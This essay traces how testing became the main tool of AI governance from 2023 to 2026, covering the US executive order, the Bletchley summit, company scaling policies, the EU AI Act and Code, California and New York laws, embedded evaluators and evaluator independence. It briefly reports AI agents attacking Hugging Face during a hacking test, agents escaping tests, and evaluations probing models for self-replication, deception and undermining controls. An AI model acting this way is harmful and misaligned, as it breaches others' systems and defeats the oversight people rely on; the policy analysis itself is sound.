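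Under the order's interim wording, a company that had run no tests had no results to send. People often describe the requirement as a duty to test, as do ITPro Today and the introduction to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Once NIST had issued guidelines, companies would report how their models did in tests based on them, which comes closer to assuming that every company tests. Even then, the order set no passing score and gave nobody the power to stop a release because of a bad score.

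The four subjects are narrower than the order's definition of red-teaming, which mentions discriminatory outputs. Other parts of the order deal with discrimination at length, but officials chose to ask companies for test results about national security.

The order's reporting requirement for models covered those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department wrote a better rule. The order also required reports on any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. By most estimates GPT-4 was below the 10^26 threshold, so the requirement for models, like the July commitments, was aimed at future models.

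Heim and Koessler defend this use of computing power as a first filter because a company can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it, whereas a capability evaluation requires a model to test. They think computing power is too crude a measure for deciding which safeguards a model needs, and would use evaluations for that. The order used computing power to decide who had to report, but it did not require any safeguards based on the evaluation results.

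Both the reporting duty and the computing threshold went beyond anything the companies had done voluntarily. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, so he did not need a vote in Congress. Donald Trump revoked the order, also without needing a vote, on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it.

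### Bletchley and the UK institute

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that developers of the most powerful systems had a particular responsibility to make them safe, "including through systems for safety testing, through evaluations". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI companies made a non-binding agreement that governments should take part in testing models before and after release.

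The UK also launched its AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023. A review of AI regulation by Convergence Analysis (2024) lists developing and conducting evaluations as one of the institute's three core functions. The institute's first major project covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and how well safeguards held up. METR, Barnes's organisation, had worked with the taskforce on evaluation.

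Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had argued that governments should not rely on companies to assess their own models. The institute therefore hired government scientists who could design their own tests. But it was not a regulator, so it needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model and couldn't stop a release. Unlike DARPA, it didn't fund the labs' research.

The table compares the year's main texts and events with what companies were already doing.

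| Text or event | What it called for | Who already did it | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May | "internal and external testing prior to release", with licences or registration | OpenAI, with GPT-4 | A licence that an agency could withdraw |
| White House commitments, July | "internal and external red-teaming", public reports, bounties | Most of the seven had internal red teams; OpenAI published system cards and paid bounties for security holes | Outside testing at all seven; protection of weights, labelling of AI content, sharing of information |
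| Amodei's testimony, July | "a rigorous battery of safety tests" | Anthropic red-teamed its models and submitted them to independent evaluators | Tests required by law, with standards to meet |
| DEF CON challenge, August | Public attacks on eight models | Anthropic had used crowdworkers and OpenAI outside experts | A contest open to thousands, with several developers' models side by side |
| Executive Order 14110, October | Reports on "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" | OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for some of the listed dangers | A legal duty to report, and a threshold of computing power |
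| Bletchley declaration and UK institute, November | "safety testing" and "evaluations" | OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with ARC | A government body with its own testers |

### The alternatives that year

A pause was the first alternative to get wide attention, though no government ordered one. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Marcus were among the thousands who signed. The pause was partly meant to give labs time to develop shared safety protocols that independent experts would audit. At the May hearing Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, but that audits, red-teaming and safety standards mattered more than a pause.

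Licensing seemed to have better prospects, since Altman, Marcus and Graham all supported it. But when Senator Mazie Hirono questioned how a licensing scheme could work, Altman explained that it was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for "what these models are capable of today". In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, proposed an independent body to license advanced models, but Congress did not create it. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman next testified to the Senate, in May 2025, the message was that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and expressly stated that it did not authorize mandatory licences, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

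Liability came up repeatedly in May. Blumenthal thought making companies answer for the harm they cause could be "the most powerful tool of all". Much of the discussion concerned Section 230, a law that protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Altman did not claim its protection for OpenAI. He wanted "a totally new approach" but did not describe one, and he could not tell Graham whether existing law would let people who suffered harm sue. Marcus distinguished reproducing other people's content from generating new content. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in June to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230, but it did not pass, so people who suffered harm still had only the existing law.

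At the July hearing, witnesses proposed stricter conditions for releasing AI systems. According to The Millennium Project's *The need for AGI regulation*, computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted companies to prove that a system was safe before the public could use it, and he wanted a regulator that could remove violators from the market. Unlike ordinary testing, this would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a model with inconclusive test results could not be released. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Bengio wanted governments to focus on limiting access to powerful systems. Neither proposal became US law.

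The most detailed plan came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and 22 colleagues published in July 2023. The group included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that regulation was needed because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, and such abilities spread quickly to other developers. They proposed that experts write safety standards, developers register with regulators and report to them, and governments ensure compliance, if necessary through penalties or licences. Under the standards, a developer would assess a model's risks before release, partly by testing for dangerous capabilities. It would also let outsiders check the assessment, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model after release.

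The executive order put the easier parts of this plan into effect. It told NIST to write voluntary guidelines and required large developers to report, a requirement that lasted until Trump revoked the order. Heim and Koessler note that Anderljung and colleagues' paper was also among the few that had suggested thresholds of computing power. The order did not require licences or make a release depend on test results. Nearly every proposal that year included testing, even several from people who wanted much more, and testing was most of what governments adopted.

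### Why testing and not something else

The continuity argument explains the form of the testing well. The definition of red-teaming, the public reports and the instruction to use existing solutions all reflect what the field was already doing. It is less clear that governments chose testing over other tools because it was familiar, since several other explanations fit the same texts.

One possible explanation for why governments adopted company testing is that the other tools needed legislation. This explains much of what happened in the United States, where every measure that took effect in 2023 was one the White House could take alone. It fits the UK less well, because the government had a majority in Parliament and still chose an institute over a law. The European Union was already writing a law, and it included model evaluations too. Heim and Koessler list evaluation among the law's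 requirements for the largest models, alongside duties to reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A government that can legislate may therefore ask for more than testing, but it still includes testing. The White House could also have sought other voluntary pledges without Congress, such as compensating victims or delaying the next model, but the published commitments contain neither.

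Governments also lacked staff and information. Durbin doubted that Congress could respond "quickly and with enough expertise", and Senator Chris Coons described the existing regulators as short of money and legal powers. When Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run the new agency, Altman offered to send recommendations. Convergence Analysis judged that government agencies had too few people and too little money and technical knowledge to develop thorough evaluations on their own. Such officials would tend to borrow the companies' methods, as one would expect from the continuity argument, but they would also have wanted tests even if no AI company had ever run one. Officials who don't know what a product can do usually start by having someone test it, and the examples in the hearings came from medicines, aeroplanes and nuclear power. Governments could therefore have adopted the general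 idea of testing before release without a precedent in AI, although they probably needed one for red-teaming.

Safety researchers also campaigned for tests, and their influence is clearest in the references to self-replication. ARC's small team tested GPT-4 for it before March. Altman recommended such a test in May, the companies promised one in July, and the executive order listed self-replication in October. Amodei named ARC in his testimony as a developer of tests for whether systems could escape control. Such an unusual worry probably would not have reached an executive order so quickly without the researchers who had built a test for it. In a 2023 survey of experts cited by Convergence Analysis, 98% of respondents agreed that labs trying to build human-level AI should use a package of measures that included dangerous-capability tests, outside audits and red-teaming.

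But many of the same people campaigned unsuccessfully for a pause, licences or proof of safety. They succeeded where the companies already agreed with them. This supports the continuity argument, or at least the claim that testing placed little burden on the companies.

There is less evidence that tests appealed to officials because they looked neutral. According to Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II*, Blumenthal wanted "objective" third parties to do the testing. Testing also suited senators with different concerns, because each could add a test. One worried about elections, another about songwriters and a third about human extinction. The July commitments put bioweapons and bias under the same heading. None of the year's main texts gives neutrality as the reason for choosing tests, though officials would have had little cause to write that down.

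The published record isn't enough to separate these explanations completely, partly because some of the same people figure in several of them. Brundage worked at OpenAI, had led the 2020 report and was an author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the influence of that work counts as both company practice and campaigning by safety researchers. Familiarity and cost are also hard to separate, because a company that already has a red team knows the practice and can promise it at little extra cost, and would probably sign for either reason. The drafts that the White House and the companies exchanged between May and July might show whether officials asked for more and the companies refused.

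The promise to label AI-generated content is the closest thing to a test of whether the companies would accept an unfamiliar measure. All seven made it even though labelling was not yet normal practice, which suggests that they would, but they set no deadline.

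## Who wrote the testing rules, 2024 to 2026

The pledges and orders of 2023 called for companies to test their models, but none specified a test result that would stop a release. Anthropic set such a rule for itself in September 2023, when it published its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first of the company safety policies. Most of the policy's elements reappear in the commitments and laws of the next three years. Whether companies shaped those texts depends on who drafted them, what the companies asked for and what they failed to get.

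### Anthropic's policy

The policy sorted models into levels and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to test for both abilities every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms, had grown fourfold. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or withhold the model.

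Anthropic chose the thresholds, designed the tests and judged the results, but it credited ARC Evals, Barnes's team, with originating the framework. OpenAI published a similar policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The companies decided the contents of their own policies within a form that a non-profit had proposed, much as Barnes had planned.

Companies can also withdraw their voluntary commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping while competitors continued would not make anyone safer.

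### Seoul and Brussels

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* with the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to decide at what point a model's risks became intolerable, explain how it would keep the risks below that point, and publish the result before the next summit, in February 2025. If it could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model.

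This has the same structure as Anthropic's policy, without the numbers. The negotiations were private, so outsiders can't say which clauses the companies asked for. The final wording suits the companies in two places. They set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and they consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" too. But most of the signatories had never published anything like a promise to stop. Several missed the deadline without consequences.

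The European Commission drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021 without using company safety policies. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and barely mentioned general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for the companies that develop such models, and the companies resisted. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and under the final law it is not one. In November 2023, after hearing from the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules with codes of conduct that carried no penalties.

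They lost that argument. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, try to make them fail, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 calls for protocols "reflecting the state of the art" but names no tests. In 2024, the state of the art in testing for dangerous capabilities was largely what a few companies and their evaluators did.

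A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, filled in the details. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations could comment on three drafts. The companies also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that these workshops gave the companies privileged access.

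A company that signs the safety chapter of the Code must write a framework, much like a company safety policy, that divides each serious risk into tiers defined by what the model can do. The company sets the tiers but must justify them to the AI Office, and it may not release a model whose risks exceed what the company's own criteria allow.

Developers complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, and Google objected to outside testing in particular. They won some changes. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to a list of risks to consider. The final version still requires outside testing, unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to postpone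 parts of the Act for two years, but the duties for general-purpose models took effect on time in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, and its first cases will reportedly concern AI agents that escaped from tests.

### California and New York

California came close to passing a much stricter law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Developers would still have chosen their own tests, but the state's attorney general could have sued them, and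 a court could then have ruled the tests inadequate.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. Anthropic wanted the state to act mainly after a company had caused harm, and it opposed a new state agency for advanced models. Wiener dropped the agency, removed criminal penalties for lying to the state and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

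Newsom then asked a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two others for advice. In a June 2025 report, they recommended more openness, protection for whistleblowers and outside checks. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report, and Newsom signed the bill that September. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. It also bars them from punishing safety staff who warn of catastrophic danger.

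SB 53 lacks the parts of SB 1047 that would have let outsiders judge a company's testing. It has no duty of reasonable care, and the final law omits the yearly audits that a July draft would have required from 2030. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they followed the EU Code or signed a federal testing agreement. It got a much narrower clause, which lets the state accept federal incident reports in place of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would put into law what leading developers already did. It thought this was worthwhile because competition might otherwise tempt a developer to cut back on those practices.

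New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language from California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But companies have 72 hours to report a serious incident in New York, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new state office will oversee them.

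| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the capability thresholds | The company | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office | The company | The company |
| If safeguards fall short | No development or release, in the extreme case | No release until the risks are acceptable by the company's criteria | Whatever the company's policy promises | Whatever the company's policy promises |
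| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | Required, with exceptions | The company must say how far it uses it | The company must say how far it uses it |
| Maximum fine | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first row is the best evidence that companies shaped the standards. Officials, legislators and academics drafted these four texts, and companies lost important arguments over all the binding ones, yet each text lets the company decide what level of ability is dangerous. However, the lobbying record shows that companies rarely had to ask for control of the thresholds, because even SB 1047 offered it. They lobbied instead against audits, lawsuits and bans, which would have let others overrule their choices.

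In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, would let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

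Involving a court would protect developers from an official acting on a whim, but proving an imminent catastrophe is much harder than pointing to a failed test. In 2023 Amodei had told the Senate that models should have to pass safety tests before release. Under that rule, a developer without a passing result would have to wait.

### Evaluations in place of standards

Safety standards for most products also start with people in the industry, so company influence alone is no scandal. In other fields, Abdu and Jacobs argue, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. They object that in AI the evaluations came first, and companies and officials talk about them as if people had already agreed on a standard. They call this the standards metaphor.

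Most AI evaluations are developed without anything like the consultation that gives a voluntary standard its authority. A team, often working alone, writes and releases a test, and a company can pick the tests that make its model look good. Yet the tests benefit from the reputation standards have for being neutral, expert and equally valid for everyone.

Abdu and Jacobs also think that writing the tests makes companies look like authorities on the subjects tested. OpenAI's safety page covers child protection, bias and elections. People in those fields have spent careers on questions that are partly moral and political, such as which stereotypes matter and whose children are at risk. If a score is treated as the answer to such questions, engineers decide them instead of the people in those fields.

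Their main example of the metaphor is the passage in Amodei's Senate testimony that compared testing AI to testing cars and aeroplanes and asked for funding for measurement research. On their reading, the comparison makes testing look like the natural way to govern AI, and the immaturity of the science then becomes a reason to delay regulation and fund technical work, with industry's expertise at the centre.

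This reading fits the passage they quote better than it fits the testimony as a whole. Amodei also asked for compulsory tests, which someone who wanted to delay regulation would be unlikely to do. The reading is a fairer description of what happened next, since Congress did not make tests compulsory and research on testing continued.

Defenders of the companies' role can reasonably reply that a rule needs a method that works, and in 2023 few people outside the companies had worked with the largest models. Abdu and Jacobs themselves note that many of the technical experts work in industry. If Congress had written ARC's 12 replication tasks into law that year, developers would still have to test whether models can count dogs in pictures, even though models can now do tasks nobody had thought of then. The EU's rules refer to the state of the art, so the tests can improve without a new vote.

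That is a strong argument for consulting the companies, but a weaker one for letting them set their own thresholds. The companies know how to get the most out of a model, but biologists and public health officials know more about how much help a novice would need to make a pathogen. How much risk the public should bear isn't a technical question. The DARPA speech tests partly separated these roles, since the labs helped write the task while the Bureau of Standards held the test recordings and kept the scores.

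The EU Code is a difficult case for Abdu and Jacobs's argument because hundreds of people deliberated over it. But they deliberated over what a company's framework must contain and left the company to choose the tests and tiers within it, so the argument still holds for that choice.

Abdu and Jacobs do not think a more formal procedure would be enough. Companies have captured standards bodies too, by paying for research, filling committees or backing rules so complicated that smaller rivals can't comply. From the 1980s, small groups of firms also set standards among themselves to avoid the delay of consulting everyone else. Abdu and Jacobs advise policymakers to settle the standard before the test and to make sure that somebody involved represents the public.

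### Who lets the testers in

Testers need access to a model regardless of who writes the rules. The UK institute needs a company's consent to test a model before release. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes used this access to test Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together later that year.

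The agreements continued after a change of government. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Abdu and Jacobs treat the new name as a sign of how far the two ideas have merged, since the centre's main work is evaluation. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to testing before release, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing*.

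An institute that depends on companies' consent has a reason to stay on good terms with them, whether or not it acts on that reason. This is hard to check because the public sees only what the institutes and companies choose to publish. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House has withheld key documents about its own voluntary scheme.

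Private evaluators have had the same problem for longer. METR has said that its early tests of models were not audits, because it worked under confidentiality agreements and lacked the access a proper evaluation would need.

In September 2026 several AI companies promised to change this by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models in training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. They would resemble the resident inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants, although those inspectors work for the government.

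The evaluators had their own conditions. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations, published an open letter that more than 100 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Miles Brundage. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for:

- evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings
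- several evaluators with different expertise, who may say where they disagree
- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with time-limited redactions for a few purposes such as security and intellectual property
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after unwelcome findings
- the access that a senior employee would have for the same work, including private conversations with staff

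Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on the same day. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture had also agreed in December 2025 to help large businesses adopt Claude and to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use it. That agreement looks like the kind of other business that the letter's first condition rules out.

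METR is a better fit. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

Three weeks later METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had not vetoed the conclusions, which were uncomfortable enough that some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence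 METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check most of its reasoning. Because they have to trust METR, its independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On 12 September, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman promised that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or on their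 successors. Transluce has six weeks on site to check whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's promise.

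### The OpenAI dismissals

Conversations with staff were already contentious. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

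The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a real confidentiality rule and still enforce it in a way that frightens people. For evaluators, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who is right. Employees know where the weak points are, and they will say less if they think a conversation could get them fired.

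Existing protections do little for employees who talk to evaluators. The open letter's condition on retaliation protects the evaluators but does not mention employees. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not those who report it to a private evaluator.

### Who pays the evaluators

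Evaluators need money as well as access. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Much of the field depends on donations, often from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for those ties.

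In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the members of the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same people moving between evaluators, funders and AI companies. The head of Guidelight, a member of the forum, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce.

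The Forum has rules on conflicts of interest, in a standard called AEF-1 that METR, Transluce and SecureBio have started to use. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in them and illustrates the problem with an invented case. A founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from a charity belonging to one of the company's investors. While he is evaluating the company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs and pending offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. No rule of this kind can remove an evaluator's fear that it won't be invited back after a harsh report.

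These are reasons to expect bias, but Bak-Coleman does not point to a result that an evaluator softened, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against it. The field is also small, so few people know the models well and have never worked for the companies that build them. But a financial auditor can't answer a question about conflicts of interest by pointing to a tough report, and the same should apply to AI evaluators. OpenAI's terms for its pilot at least include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

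*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies, which would no longer choose their own evaluators. Congress would have to create the body. The proposal is modelled on the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. The Federation favours private auditors under public supervision partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

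Assigning auditors addresses their fear of not being invited back, since the company would no longer choose them. The weak point is the funding, because paying the fees would be voluntary. A company that expected a bad report could stay out unless Congress or its customers gave it a reason to join.

### A public examiner returns

In July 2026 NIST returned to something like the common task framework by launching AI Technology Evaluation, a platform where developers can submit models for testing on data that outsiders cannot see (NIST, 2026). An organization such as a hospital or laboratory supplies the data and a task that matters to it. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring and publishes the scores with their uncertainty, so developers cannot choose which results to show.

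This brings back the outside examiner and withheld data of the 1980s, but so far on a tiny scale. The platform opened with three tests and results for one model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. None of them tests for dangerous capabilities. NIST warns that scores may not carry over to other data, and it does not endorse models that do well.

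Taking part in NIST's tests is voluntary. DARPA could make testing a condition of a grant, but NIST can offer developers only a careful measurement and a place on a leaderboard.

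## What testing cost the companies, 2023 to 2026

According to the continuity argument, companies accepted testing in 2023 partly because it cost them less than licences, liability or a pause would have.

To test a model, a developer spends money on testers and computing and takes skilled staff off other work. It may also have to delay the release until the tests finish. If the results are bad, it may have to add safeguards, limit who can use the model or abandon the release.

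### Money and computing

Developers rarely publish what they spend on testing, so outsiders have to piece together an estimate. Barnes suggested in 2023 that a few percent of the cost of a training run would be reasonable, and expected runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. For a run of $300 million and a share of 3%, that gives

$300 million × 0.03 = $9 million

Testing could cost between $4 million (2% of a $200 million training cost) and $25 million (5% of $500 million). The assumed training costs were realistic, since Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

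The public budgets mostly belong to organisations other than the companies. Anthropic paid the crowdworkers in its 2022 experiment at least $60,000, by its researchers' rough estimate. METR raised about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which collects money from large donors, but the money supports the whole organisation for several years. In April 2023 the UK gave £100 million, then about $125 million, to the taskforce that became its testing institute, nearly 14 times the $9 million in the example. In March 2024 the US Congress allowed the US institute up to $10 million.

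The comparison is rough, because the UK money covers research as well as tests of many companies' models. Still, taxpayers and donors paid for much of the outside testing in these years. The companies mainly contributed access to their models and some staff time.

Companies' own spending has since grown. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or $200 million a year. That would be 3% of a training budget of about $6.7 billion.

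Tests also became more expensive to run safely. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then required stronger isolation and monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored models use to produce their output.

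### Staff, time and the shortened tests of 2025

OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, and that some testers had less than a week before the planned launch of o3, a model trained to reason at length. One person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests.

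OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is partly plausible, since a program can run thousands of questions overnight. The six months for GPT-4 also included fixing faults, so the two periods aren't directly comparable. But automation doesn't give an outside expert more time to try a new line of attack.

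METR's account of o3, published a few days later, supports the complaint. METR wrote that it had tested the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolding, and that it expected higher performance with more effort. Its scores are therefore a lower bound on o3's capabilities, though a safety decision depends on the most the model can do. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

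An earlier warning came in 2024, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The companies had good reason to hurry, because delay can cost far more than testing. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer of Heron, expects the model to bring in an extra $50 million a week. Four more weeks of tests could cost it $200 million, more than 20 times its $9 million testing bill. Some of that revenue would only be delayed, but some would go to a competitor that launched first.

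OpenAI addressed this problem in its safety policy the same month, writing that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic followed similar reasoning in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Both companies kept testing but loosened their promises about how they would act on the results, which suggests that they saw acting on the results as a greater burden than testing.

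In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. It was the second delay in four weeks, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI had more reason to wait than with a model on its own servers, because it could not recall the weights once people had copied them. It released the model in early August.

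### Support for tests without consequences

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, AI policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that evaluations appealed partly because they "place fairly little burden on industry" as long as compliance isn't too demanding. He adds that they seemed scientifically neutral and that every political camp could accept them in principle. Leicht, who wants evaluations to succeed, offers the point about burden as an observation and doesn't cite officials who chose testing for that reason. His explanation fits the undemanding pledges of 2023.

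Leicht worries more about testers repeatedly publishing alarming results while companies release the models anyway. Either the results show serious danger and the release is a scandal, or they only show where the technology is heading and the alarm about the current model is overblown. The testers lose credibility in both cases. Leicht imagines opponents of a future law dismissing a warning about a much more dangerous model by pointing out that evaluators had worried about o1, OpenAI released it anyway, and nothing terrible happened.

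Leicht recommends that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, turn each set of results into advice, ranging from "don't release this at all" to unrestricted release. Testers should also say whether a result concerns the present model or the likely abilities of later ones.

The risk is real, but companies did act on some test results. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to keep their models from helping with biological weapons, and these safeguards also used computing. Early that year, Anthropic's researchers reported that an experimental set of filters against dangerous requests added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. The companies still sold their models, so customers and competitors saw little sign that a test could stop a release.

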